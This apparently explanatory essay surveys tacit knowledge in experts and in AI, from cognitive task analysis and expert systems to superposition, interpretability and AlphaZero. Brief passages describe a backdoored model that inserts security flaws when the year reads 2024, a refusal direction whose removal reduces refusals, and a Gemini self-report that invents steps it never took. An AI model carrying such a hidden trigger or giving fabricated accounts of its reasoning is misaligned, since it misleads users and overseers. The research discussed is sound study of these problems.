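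The choice of cases also affects what a weight means. The patients' cholesterol levels in the doctors' study ran only from 6.5 to 8.0. If they had all been between 7.2 and 7.3, cholesterol would have had almost no weight, however much the doctors cared about it. A doctor's statement of how important cholesterol is in general may therefore be true even if it doesn't match the weight found in the study. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that a test of self-insight compares two models that the researcher has to infer, one from the person's decisions and one from the person's description, so a mismatch may come from an error in either.

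### Models that outperform the people they copy

An equation fitted to a professional's judgements leaves out much of what the professional does, yet it often predicts outcomes better than they do. Psychologists call replacing a person with a model of their judgements "bootstrapping". The researcher can build the model from what the person said about each case, without knowing any outcomes.

The usual explanation is that people are inconsistent. They may judge the same case differently when they are tired or have just seen a very different one. The model applies the person's average policy to every case, so it keeps what they generally get right and drops the inconsistency.

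A formula known as the lens model equation makes this precise. Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, used it to analyse results for 259 different tasks from 78 papers. In the formula, the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between their judgements and the outcomes, is

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's judgements. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, so it is high if the judge weights the cues properly. C shows whether the judge gets anything right that the weighted sums miss.

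The model of the judge has an accuracy of G × Rₑ, because it follows its weighted sum perfectly. Suppose G is 0.8, Rₑ is 0.7 and Rₛ is 0.8. The model's accuracy is then 0.56, and the judge's is 0.45 if C is zero. The judge does better than the model only if C is above about 0.26. Kaufmann (2016) collected 1,110 such models from 52 tasks and counts a model as successful whenever G × Rₑ is greater than the judge's accuracy.

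A model can do better than the judge without having the right weights. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, argued that even sums with random weights could outperform real judges, as long as each cue counted in the right direction. Different weights often lead to similar predictions, as the imaginary doctor's stated and fitted weights did. A model's success is therefore poor evidence that the researcher has discovered how the professional decides, or that the professional weights the cues wisely.

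These comparisons require numbers for both the cues and the outcome. A doctor at a bedside may notice something about a patient's face that is not in the notes. If that impression improves the doctor's judgement, C will rise, because the doctor will be right in ways that the recorded cues cannot explain. If C is close to zero, the part of the judgement that the equation cannot explain is probably mostly inconsistency rather than tacit knowledge. An expert who says "I can't explain it, I just know" may be using tacit knowledge or may be judging inconsistently, and researchers can tell which only by checking the expert's judgements against the outcomes.

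## Getting knowledge out of experts and into machines

A model fitted to a doctor's judgements can use only the cues that someone has recorded. Anyone who wants to train a new doctor, or build a machine to do part of the job, must first find out which cues matter. The obvious approach is to ask the expert, and psychologists have developed ways of asking that avoid some of the problems with self-reports. Engineers have also found ways to build a skill into a machine without asking the expert.

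### Thinking aloud

A person who thinks aloud says whatever is on their mind while they do a task. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, tried to establish which of these reports researchers can trust. They argue that people can report what they are attending to because it is in working memory. If a researcher asks about something that never entered working memory, people cannot report it and have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon think this explains the mistakes that Nisbett and Wilson found.

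Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head has to remember intermediate results, such as 7 × 45 = 315, and can report them. People can say much less about automatic steps such as recognising something familiar, which may take only a twentieth to a tenth of a second.

Talking can also change how people think. Ericsson and Simon predict that people who only voice thoughts already in words will think as they normally do, while people who have to put images into words may slow down. But people who have to explain their thinking may start to think differently, because explaining requires information they would not otherwise have considered.

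Earlier experiments fit these predictions. In one by Karpf, people worked out which feature distinguished pairs of letters. The 40 who thought aloud solved about as many problems as the 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer. Gagné and Smith asked people to give a reason for every move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. They found shorter solutions than people who gave no reasons, and later did better on a harder version. Because giving reasons improved their solutions, what they said is a poor guide to how people solve the puzzle when nobody asks for reasons.

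The wording of a question also affects the answer. Asking "How did you do these tasks?" can lead people to theorise, and they may describe how the tasks should be done. It is easier for them to rely on memory when the question is about a particular occasion. In one early use of this approach, researchers asked pilots back from combat to recall a time when they had felt badly disoriented, and what they had seen, heard or felt. Ericsson and Simon also give more weight to a step that someone mentions unprompted than to a "yes" when the researcher suggests it.

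### Going through one incident several times

A fire commander can hardly think aloud for a researcher during a fire, so Klein's group interviewed commanders afterwards. Their technique, the critical decision method, became the best-known form of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what people notice, know and decide while doing difficult work. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, looked for an incident, usually from the previous three months, that a less experienced person might not have handled well. Brown, Power and Gore (2024), in *Cognitive Task Analysis*, divide the interview into four passes through the incident:

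1. The expert tells the story from start to finish, with as few interruptions as possible.
2. The interviewer tells it back and the expert corrects it. Together they draw up a timeline and mark the turning points.
3. The expert goes through the story again, and the interviewer stops at each turning point to ask what the expert noticed, what it meant, what they expected to happen and what else they considered.
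4. The interviewer asks "what if" questions, such as what a novice would have done.

Klein and MacGregor's interviews produced very specific answers. One commander had ordered a crowd to move back after remembering a billboard that crashed into the street when fire burned away its supports. He would probably not have mentioned the billboard if asked a general question about how to manage a fire. Commanders also described judging the heat of a fire by the colour of its smoke. The same method helped the neonatal nurses put into words the signs they used to recognise infection.

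Experts may still misremember what happened. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, cites a study in which people described incidents the same way three and five months after a first interview. But people can repeat a mistaken account just as consistently. Answers to the "what if" questions may be useful for training, but they are weaker evidence of how the expert decided, because they are speculative.

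Simulated incidents avoid part of this problem, because the researcher knows what happened and can give many people the same case. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes a study in which 102 anaesthesiologists worked through simulated emergencies and then explained their decisions. Simulation also makes interviewing easier, and Militello included it in a simpler set of methods developed for the US Navy. After a six-hour workshop, 23 graduate students could use these methods to get relevant and accurate information from firefighters and naval technicians.

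### What surgeons leave out

To measure how much experts leave out, researchers need a full list of what the experts could have said. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three surgeons teaching colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. The surgeons were known as outstanding teachers and had been told to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An interviewer then reviewed the films and questioned the surgeons about their decisions. From these interviews, the researchers drew up a list of 26 essential steps and a separate list of decisions, and checked how much of each list the surgeons had covered while teaching.

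| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps with an explanation of how to do them | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The surgeons often said what to do without saying how. Surgeon C mentioned half the steps but explained only about a quarter.

These figures do not directly measure expert opacity. The list includes getting the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, and a surgeon who leaves these steps out could probably still describe them. The list could also be incomplete, because it came from the same three surgeons and would miss anything that none of them could put into words.

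For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three surgeons teaching cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then recruited three other surgeons for cognitive task analysis to help build a "gold standard" list of 46 steps.

| Type of step | Number on the list | Average number left out | Share left out |
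|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Actions | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

The three teachers explained how to do only 13% of the actions. In later interviews, they described an average of 44% of the 46 steps without help and 66% with prompting, so prompting recovered about 11 of the 26 steps they had left out. These 11 look like Collins's relational tacit knowledge, which people can put into words if someone asks the right question. The surgeons may have been unable to describe some of the remaining 15 or so, or they may do the operation differently from the surgeons who helped build the list.

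In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) asked ten trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past an injury, into the main artery of the thigh. The four who described it from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. Five others had instruments and visual aids, which helped them describe the steps more fully. The researchers chose the remaining surgeon at random for a cognitive task analysis interview, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting description. This description was about 70% more complete and accurate than the others. Since only one surgeon had this interview, some of the difference could be due to the surgeon rather than the method.

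The extra detail seems to help learners. Brown and colleagues cite a review of 20 studies in which training based on cognitive task analysis had an average effect size of 0.87. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee did better than about 81% of the comparison group. But better results do not prove that the description matches how experts work, because a step can help a beginner even if experts no longer think about it.

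Cognitive task analysis is also slow. Sullivan and colleagues estimate that theirs took about 30 hours and say a trained analyst typically needs 30 to 35 hours to capture one hour of expertise.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Engineers faced the same difficulty when they built expert systems, programs that imitate an expert by applying a large set of rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed the expert and wrote down the rules. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) wrote that much of an expert's knowledge stays private because the expert is unable, rather than unwilling, to share it, but he thought someone else could uncover it by carefully working through many specific cases with the expert.

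The program PUFF, which diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests, shows how this worked. One of its 55 rules says, roughly, that there is strong evidence of emphysema if all of these are true:

- The patient's airways are at least mildly obstructed.
- The lungs are at least mildly impaired in passing gas into the blood.
- Total lung capacity is at least 110% of the predicted value.
- The percentage of air left in the lungs after breathing out is at least 10 points higher than predicted.

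According to Feigenbaum, no medical textbook contained PUFF's rules. The engineers worked them out with an expert from 100 carefully chosen cases. They added rules as they learned them, ran more cases and looked for mistakes. The expert was sometimes surprised or frustrated to see a wrong diagnosis follow logically from the existing rules. PUFF was then run on 150 new cases, and its diagnoses matched expert diagnoses about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how close a match the researchers required. The engineers had spent less than 50 hours in discussion with the expert.

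PUFF's rules, like a weighted sum, could match the expert's diagnoses without describing how the expert reached them. Lung diagnosis was also well suited to rules, because the breathing test had already turned much of the relevant information into numbers. An engineer writing rules to recognise a sick-looking face would first have had to work out what to measure.

The difficulty of getting enough knowledge out of experts became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, an idea that the textbook chapter *Learning Linear Causal Models* traces to Feigenbaum. The chapter adds that many tasks have no human expert to interview. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, noted that the usual approach assumes that the knowledge already exists and that some expert can put it into words. They drew on their work in computer chip design to suggest what to do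 when these assumptions do not hold.

### Rules from examples

Donald Michie, an AI researcher in Edinburgh, favoured asking experts for examples instead of rules. In this method, known as rule induction, an expert classifies a set of cases and a program looks for rules that give the same answers. Michie set the chess problem that led Ross Quinlan to develop ID3, one of the best-known rule induction programs.

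Suppose a greengrocer has sorted eight melons into four ripe and four unripe ones. Someone has also recorded whether each melon has a yellow patch, sounds hollow when tapped, and is large. The program looks for the question that best separates the ripe melons from the unripe ones. It measures the uncertainty in a group as

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of ripe melons. H is 1 bit when half the melons are ripe, and 0 when all or none are. For each question, the program calculates the average uncertainty that remains after splitting the melons by the answer, giving larger groups more weight. It then subtracts this from the original 1 bit.

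| Question | If yes | If no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow patch? | 4 ripe, 1 unripe | 3 unripe | 0.55 bits |
| Hollow sound? | 4 ripe, 2 unripe | 2 unripe | 0.31 bits |
| Large? | 2 ripe, 2 unripe | 2 ripe, 2 unripe | 0 bits |

The program first checks each melon for a yellow patch, and five have one. If only one of these five is unripe, and it is also the only one that does not sound hollow, checking the sound separates it from the ripe melons. The program has then found the rule that a melon is ripe if it has a yellow patch and sounds hollow. The greengrocer never stated this rule and might be surprised by it.

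In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases. The rules induced from examples gave the right diagnosis more often than the rules based on what a plant disease expert had told them, as one would expect if experts cannot fully explain their decisions.

Rule induction removes only part of the bottleneck. If nobody had thought to record how the melons sounded, the program could not have found the rule. With only eight melons, it might also find a rule that fits those eight by coincidence. A rule about two features is easy to read, but a program can produce a set of rules too long for anyone to follow.

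### Learning a skill that nobody has stated

A neural network can learn from the raw image, so nobody has to choose the features in advance. Suppose an engineer wants a network to sex chicks from photographs. A professional sexer labels each photograph "male" or "female". For each one, the network produces a probability p that the chick is male. The engineer scores the network with a penalty:

- −ln p if the sexer's label is "male"
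- −ln (1 − p) if the sexer's label is "female"

If the label is "male", a network that gave "male" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11, while one that gave it 0.1 gets 2.30. The training procedure calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the penalty and adjusts the weights to reduce it, repeating this until the network's answers mostly match the labels.

The sexer labels each chick with one word and never has to describe the shape of the bump. The network may learn to respond to this shape because doing so reduces the penalty, but training does not require it to produce a rule for telling the chicks apart. The network stores what it learns in its weights, so the skill can be as unstated in the machine as it was in the sexer.

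However, the network may not have learned the chick sexer's method. If the photographer used a warmer lamp for the males, the network could match the labels perfectly by responding to the colour of the light. It can also learn the sexer's mistakes. An engineer could avoid those mistakes by waiting until the chicks grew up and labelling each photograph with the chick's actual sex. The network might then become more accurate than the sexer, without having learned from any expert's judgement.

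The economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea to explain why computers had replaced people in some kinds of work but not others. Programmers could automate much bookkeeping because they could write down the rules. They had more trouble with tasks that people do without knowing the rules, such as persuading a customer or cleaning an unfamiliar room. Autor called this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox" and described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings, as they do in a factory, so that it has fewer situations to handle, or they can let it learn from examples. In 2014 Autor was cautious about how far learning from examples would go, but the method has since produced fluent language models.

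### Recording experts' reasoning for language models

Although machines can learn without explanations, AI developers have begun to ask experts for them again. Language models often write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can train them on examples of this text written by people. *BC Protocol* (Zou and Xu, 2026) argues that experts who write such examples alone skip steps that seem obvious to them. It proposes recording a conversation instead, in which a knowledge engineer questions the expert's judgements and asks what would have changed them. These questions are much like the "what if" questions in the critical decision method. One hour of conversation can produce 10 to 20 training examples.

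Zou and Xu tested this on judgements about fiction, acting as the engineer and the expert themselves. They compared 20 examples from their conversations with 20 that the expert had written alone. Three language models rated all 40 without being told which were which. The conversations scored much higher for how natural the reasoning seemed, averaging 4.80 against 1.30. They did not score significantly higher for completeness, although incompleteness was the main problem Zou and Xu had set out to solve. The expert's own writing packed in more information.

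The large difference in naturalness may mostly reflect the difference between speech and writing. Reasoning that sounds natural also may not show how the expert actually reached a judgement, especially when the expert has to defend it. A model trained on these conversations might learn to justify its answers as an expert would, without learning how experts reach theirs.

### Studying experts with methods made for AI

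Researchers have also studied people using methods designed to explain AI systems. *Reversing the Lens* (Rahman, Mishra and Hu, 2025) examines how operators tune a particle accelerator at the SLAC laboratory in California. The operators adjust 27 settings to make its X-ray pulses as intense as possible, and the full set can be adjusted in about 10²⁸ different orders. The researchers analysed about 350,000 entries from the operators' logs between 2009 and 2022 instead of interviewing them about how they did this.

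They divided the operators into those with less than one year of experience, one to four years, and more than four. For each group, they drew a graph with settings as points and stronger links between settings that appeared together more often in the logs. A program then looked for clusters of settings with strong links to each other and weak links to the rest.

All three groups of operators had nearly the same three clusters: settings for steering the beam, settings for its energy and compression, and everything else. The links became closer with experience, and the change was larger from the novices to the middle group than from the middle group to the experts. Rahman and colleagues conclude that operators at every level divide the task into the same manageable parts, and that experience changes how they work within each part.

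The clusters might also reflect how the accelerator works. Anyone steering the beam has to use the steering settings, so these would appear together in the logs however the operator thought about the task. The logs also leave out anything the operators did not write down. Interviews could help, because operators may be able to say what they were trying to achieve with an adjustment even if they cannot explain how they knew which one to make.

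## What makes a neural network opaque

Developers can read every weight in a neural network and still be unable to explain its decisions. In 2016, Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity. A company may keep its model secret, a person may lack the technical training to understand it, or the calculation may be so unlike human reasoning that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. Suppose a bank's model turns down a customer for a loan. Even if the bank published the model and the customer had a degree in computer science, the customer could check the arithmetic behind the refusal but might still not know the reason for it.

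Neural networks are opaque partly because of their size. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a chess network with 270 million weights, which would take more than eight years to read at one per second. But size isn't the only reason. If PUFF, the program that diagnosed lung disease, had a million rules instead of 55, a reader could still understand any one of them, because each rule mentions things like lung capacity. A weight of 0.37, however, shows only how strongly one unit affects another, not what either unit responds to.

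Developers may also be unable to explain why training produced these weights rather than others. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) points out that the outcome of training is sensitive to tiny changes in the data, including the order of the examples. Two networks trained on the same photographs of chicks in a different order could therefore have different weights, and perhaps different ways of telling the chicks apart.

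### How training spreads a concept over many units

A neural network trained on raw images may learn features that nobody recognises. Ratti (2026) gives an example from psychiatry in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Researchers who prepare brain scans by hand choose what to measure, such as the thickness of the cortex, and a colleague can ask them why. The measurements a neural network learns may not correspond to anything in psychiatry.

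Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity Zednik applied to AI, calls this problem representational opacity. Ratti explains that the network's representations are implicit, so someone has to work out what they refer to. They are also distributed, so a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units rather than to one unit.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single unit in a neural network often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to people. Such units are like the red lamps in a screen. The screen has no orange lamp, so it makes orange from a lot of red light and some green, and the same red lamps also help to make purple and white. Someone who watched only the red lamps could not tell which colour was on the screen.

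### Three concepts in two units

A neural network may be opaque partly because it represents more concepts than it has units. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this hypothesis, called superposition, in which the patterns for different concepts overlap.

Suppose a small network uses two units, A and B, to track whether a text is about chess, cycling or wine. Each topic produces its own pattern of activations, the numbers the units pass on.

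| Topic | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Cycling | −0.87 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0 | −1.00 |

On a graph with unit A on the horizontal axis and unit B on the vertical axis, these patterns are three arrows of length 1, each at 120 degrees to the other two. Researchers therefore call such patterns directions. Unit B responds equally to chess and cycling, so nobody could tell from unit B alone which one a text was about.

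One can measure how strongly a topic is present by multiplying each unit's activation by the topic's number for that unit and adding the results. For a text about chess, the reading for chess is 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.50 × 0.50, or about 1. The reading for cycling is 0.87 × (−0.87) + 0.50 × 0.50, or about −0.5, and the reading for wine is also −0.5. The cycling and wine readings should be zero, and this error is called interference. The network can remove it here by treating every negative reading as zero.

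Interference does more harm when a text is about several topics, because their patterns add together. The readings below treat negative numbers as zero.

| Topics in the text | Unit A | Unit B | Chess reading | Cycling reading | Wine reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chess and cycling | 0 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

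If a text is about two of the topics, each seems half as strong as it is. If it is about all three, their patterns cancel out, and the text looks the same as one about none of them.

This matters little if the topics are rare. If each appears independently in one text in 100, only about three texts in 10,000 contain more than one, whereas if each appears in half of all texts, half the texts do. Sharing units is therefore a good way to store many concepts that rarely occur together.

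Concepts also tend to interfere less in larger networks. The interference between two concepts is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is −0.5 in this example. For two random directions among 10,000 units, it would typically be about 0.01 in size. Such a network could hold far more than 10,000 concepts with little confusion, but anyone inspecting a single unit would find traces of a great many of them.

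Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues note that units can come to serve several concepts even when a network has enough units for each concept to have its own, so superposition may not be the only cause.

### Finding the concepts and testing them

Interpretability researchers try to recover the directions from the activations. If they already know which concept they want, they can use a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict from the activations whether, say, a text is about chess. If they do not know what to look for, they can use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns a large set of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each set of activations as

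activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where each z shows how strongly that direction is present. Training reduces the penalty

(size of the error)² + λ × (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first part favours accuracy, and the second favours using few directions at a time. The researcher chooses λ to set the balance between them. If the method is given the activations for many texts about chess, cycling or wine, it should find the three arrows, because most texts would then need only one. A person or another program still has to work out what each direction stands for, usually by looking at the texts in which it is strongest.

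A network may represent a concept without using it, much as the doctors looked at family history without letting it affect their prescriptions. Researchers therefore strengthen or weaken a direction and see whether the network's behaviour changes. In some language models, for instance, adding a particular direction makes the model more likely to refuse a request, and removing it makes the model less likely to refuse. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may represent refusal in other ways too.

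Researchers also trace how parts of a network work together, and call such a group a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) counts a circuit that identifies who receives something among the best-supported examples. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Anna". Some parts of the circuit detect that one name appears twice, others suppress that name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer. A person can follow this explanation, and researchers can test it by disabling one of the parts.

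### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues still found many human chess concepts represented in its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that human players did not already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

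AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones it had considered, and searched for a direction v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the network's activations in the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those in a worse one. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results, as in the reading for chess above. A direction that passes this test may represent something that the preferred plan increases, such as how active the pieces are. Schut and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, to find things that a good plan avoids.

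Most of the directions the researchers found were not useful. They first tested whether each concept could be taught, using earlier versions of AlphaZero as students. They chose students that picked the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, then trained them on some of these positions and tested them on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the directions. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the remainder because these were not clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games. About 17 of every 1,000 directions survived both stages.

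The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

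| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error (a measure of how much an average might vary by chance) of 0.12. The usual formula gives at least 0.3 for 13 results this varied, so the gain is less certain but still unlikely to be pure luck.

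It is harder to say what the grandmasters learned. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters routinely look for unusual ideas anyway.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the same square. This weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept but two of the four new ones.

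Schut and colleagues describe the concept as a way of exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term aims, but they say this description may be incomplete. They also find it hard to say exactly what its puzzles have in common. The grandmasters may therefore have learned something from a machine that neither they nor the researchers could fully explain, much as chick sexers learn from one bird after another.

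### What interpretability cannot yet do

Detailed explanations of this kind are still rare. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most of the successful ones concern narrow tasks with fixed inputs. A circuit usually accounts for a single word of a language model's output, and Barez and colleagues say that researchers still struggle to explain behaviour over a long answer. They also cite a 2026 study in which AI agents that had only transcripts of a model's behaviour predicted how it would behave in altered situations just as well as agents that also had tools for reading its activations.

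The directions researchers find may not be the only possible ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder can divide up the same network's activity in more than one way. Two researchers could therefore describe the network using different concepts, and both descriptions could fit its activations well. Psychologists face a similar difficulty when a weighted sum and a simple rule both predict a magistrate's decisions. Looking inside the network gives researchers more evidence, but does not always show which description is correct.

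The concepts people can recognise may also be the less important ones. Lomasov and colleagues could read human chess concepts, such as control of the centre, from the early layers of their network with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which they say drive its superior play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. For a concept present in half of all positions, guessing would be right 50% of the time. In its deeper layers, the network may use ideas that chess players have no words for, or it may represent familiar ones in a form the researchers' method could not read.

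Even a successful reading of a network's activations may not help anyone fix a problem. In one experiment described by Barez and colleagues, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the text gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Later researchers could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether the harmful behaviour had been triggered, but standard safety training had failed to remove it.

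### Explaining a model from the outside

Doctors and loan officers rarely have the time or access to study a network's activations. They are more likely to see a post-hoc explanation that another program produces by comparing the model's inputs and outputs. One common type is a surrogate model, a simple model that approximates a complicated one. The weighted sum that psychologists fit to a doctor's prescriptions is in effect a surrogate for the doctor. To explain a single decision, a popular method called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a surrogate to those outputs.

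A common way to explain a network's answer about an image is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced the answer. One way to make such a map is to calculate how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes a network that recognised pictures of horses correctly, but only because all the horse pictures it had learned from carried a watermark. A map that highlighted the watermark instead of the horse would be a clear sign of this problem.

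Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who favours models simple enough to understand directly, argues that post-hoc explanations must misdescribe the model, because a completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model and make the original unnecessary. Rudin also says that saliency maps do "not explain anything except where the network is looking". A map might highlight the bump on a chick without showing whether the network was responding to its shape, size or colour.

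Rudin's first argument is too strong. A simpler explanation has to leave something out, but it can still be right about what it includes, as a street map can be right about the streets without showing the houses. The danger is that users cannot tell where an explanation is wrong. If a surrogate gives the same answers as the model in 90% of cases, it must be wrong about the model in the other 10%. It may also be wrong in the 90%, because two models can agree for different reasons, like the doctor who goes by body weight and the one who goes by blood pressure. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which these methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

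Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but argue that doctors can still benefit from them. In a 2024 study, radiologists using AI to find lung lesions on X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps. With the maps, they were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. In another study, explanations helped people predict how a model's answer would change if the input changed. Hatherley and colleagues add that a doctor can combine an explanation with other information, such as how reliable the system is and what data its developers used.

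In other studies they cite, however, explanations made people rely on a machine too much or led to worse decisions than the machine's answer alone. In another, explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. Whether an explanation helps therefore depends on the task and the people using it, so developers would have to test it in each setting.

The defence is convincing about usefulness but does not address Rudin's objection about faithfulness. A saliency map could help a radiologist find a lesion by drawing attention to a part of the X-ray that deserves a second look, even if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. Such a map is not good enough for someone who wants to know whether the model relied on a watermark.

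### Can a network have tacit knowledge?

Whether a network that sexes chicks correctly has tacit knowledge depends partly on what happens inside it. Budding discusses an account by the philosopher Martin Davies, who placed tacit knowledge between two other ways of following a rule, explicit knowledge and mere conformity. A program like PUFF has explicit knowledge because its rules are written down and it consults them. A system merely conforms to a rule if its answers happen to fit the rule.

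A network can conform to a rule without tacitly knowing it, because the same answers can fit several rules. Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats and dogs perfectly. Its answers might fit both the rule that cats have pointed ears and dogs have floppy ones, and the rule that cats have slit pupils and dogs have round ones. On Davies's account, the network has tacit knowledge of a rule only if a single structure inside it corresponds to that rule and causes all the answers the rule covers. A network that had memorised each answer separately would therefore not tacitly know the rule.

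Davies doubted that neural networks could meet these conditions, but Budding argues that language models can. The main evidence is an experiment in which researchers altered a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The change also affected answers to related questions, such as one about walking to the tower, where the model mentioned passing Berlin's Brandenburg Gate. If one alteration changes many related answers, they probably had a common cause inside the model. Budding calls the evidence preliminary, and the alteration may instead have overridden the original fact without changing the part of the model that stored it.

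Some philosophers would still not call this knowledge. On a common view, knowing that Paris is the capital of France requires having the concepts of a country and a capital, and philosophers disagree about whether a structure in a network amounts to having a concept. But the same objection applies to some human skills. A cyclist who steers along the right curve may have no concept of the angle of imbalance, yet Polanyi said that the cyclist knows how to ride.

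Budding also distinguishes a rule that is only hard to find from a structure that nobody could describe even in principle. Much of the chick sexers' skill was of the first kind, since Biederman and Shiffrar described it on one page. The circuit that picks out "Anna" is similar. AlphaZero's concepts could be of either kind, because nobody has described them well so far but someone still might.

Davies's account therefore gives a reasonable sense in which a network can have tacit knowledge, but it leaves out part of what makes experts puzzling. Chick sexers can talk and try to explain their decisions, yet they cannot do so fully. AlphaZero's lack of explanations for its moves is unsurprising because it cannot use language.

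## Whether language models can report how they decide

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model will give a fluent account of its reasons when asked. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and then describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think the account most likely imitated what human writers say about their work.

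An imitated account can still be true by luck, so Comșa and Shanahan count a self-report as introspection only if it is accurate and was partly caused by the internal state it describes. Both conditions are hard to check in people but easier to check in a language model, because researchers can ask it the same question many times, change one thing, and read or alter its activations.

### Planting a hint

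In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question and note its usual answer. They then repeat the question with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a note that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

The test resembles the stocking study, except that the model can answer again with no memory of the first time. Nisbett and Wilson could not tell which students the word pairs had influenced, but researchers using a hint test can usually tell which answers the hint changed. They cannot always tell because, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*, a model may answer the same question differently when asked again, and even removing a comma can change its answer.

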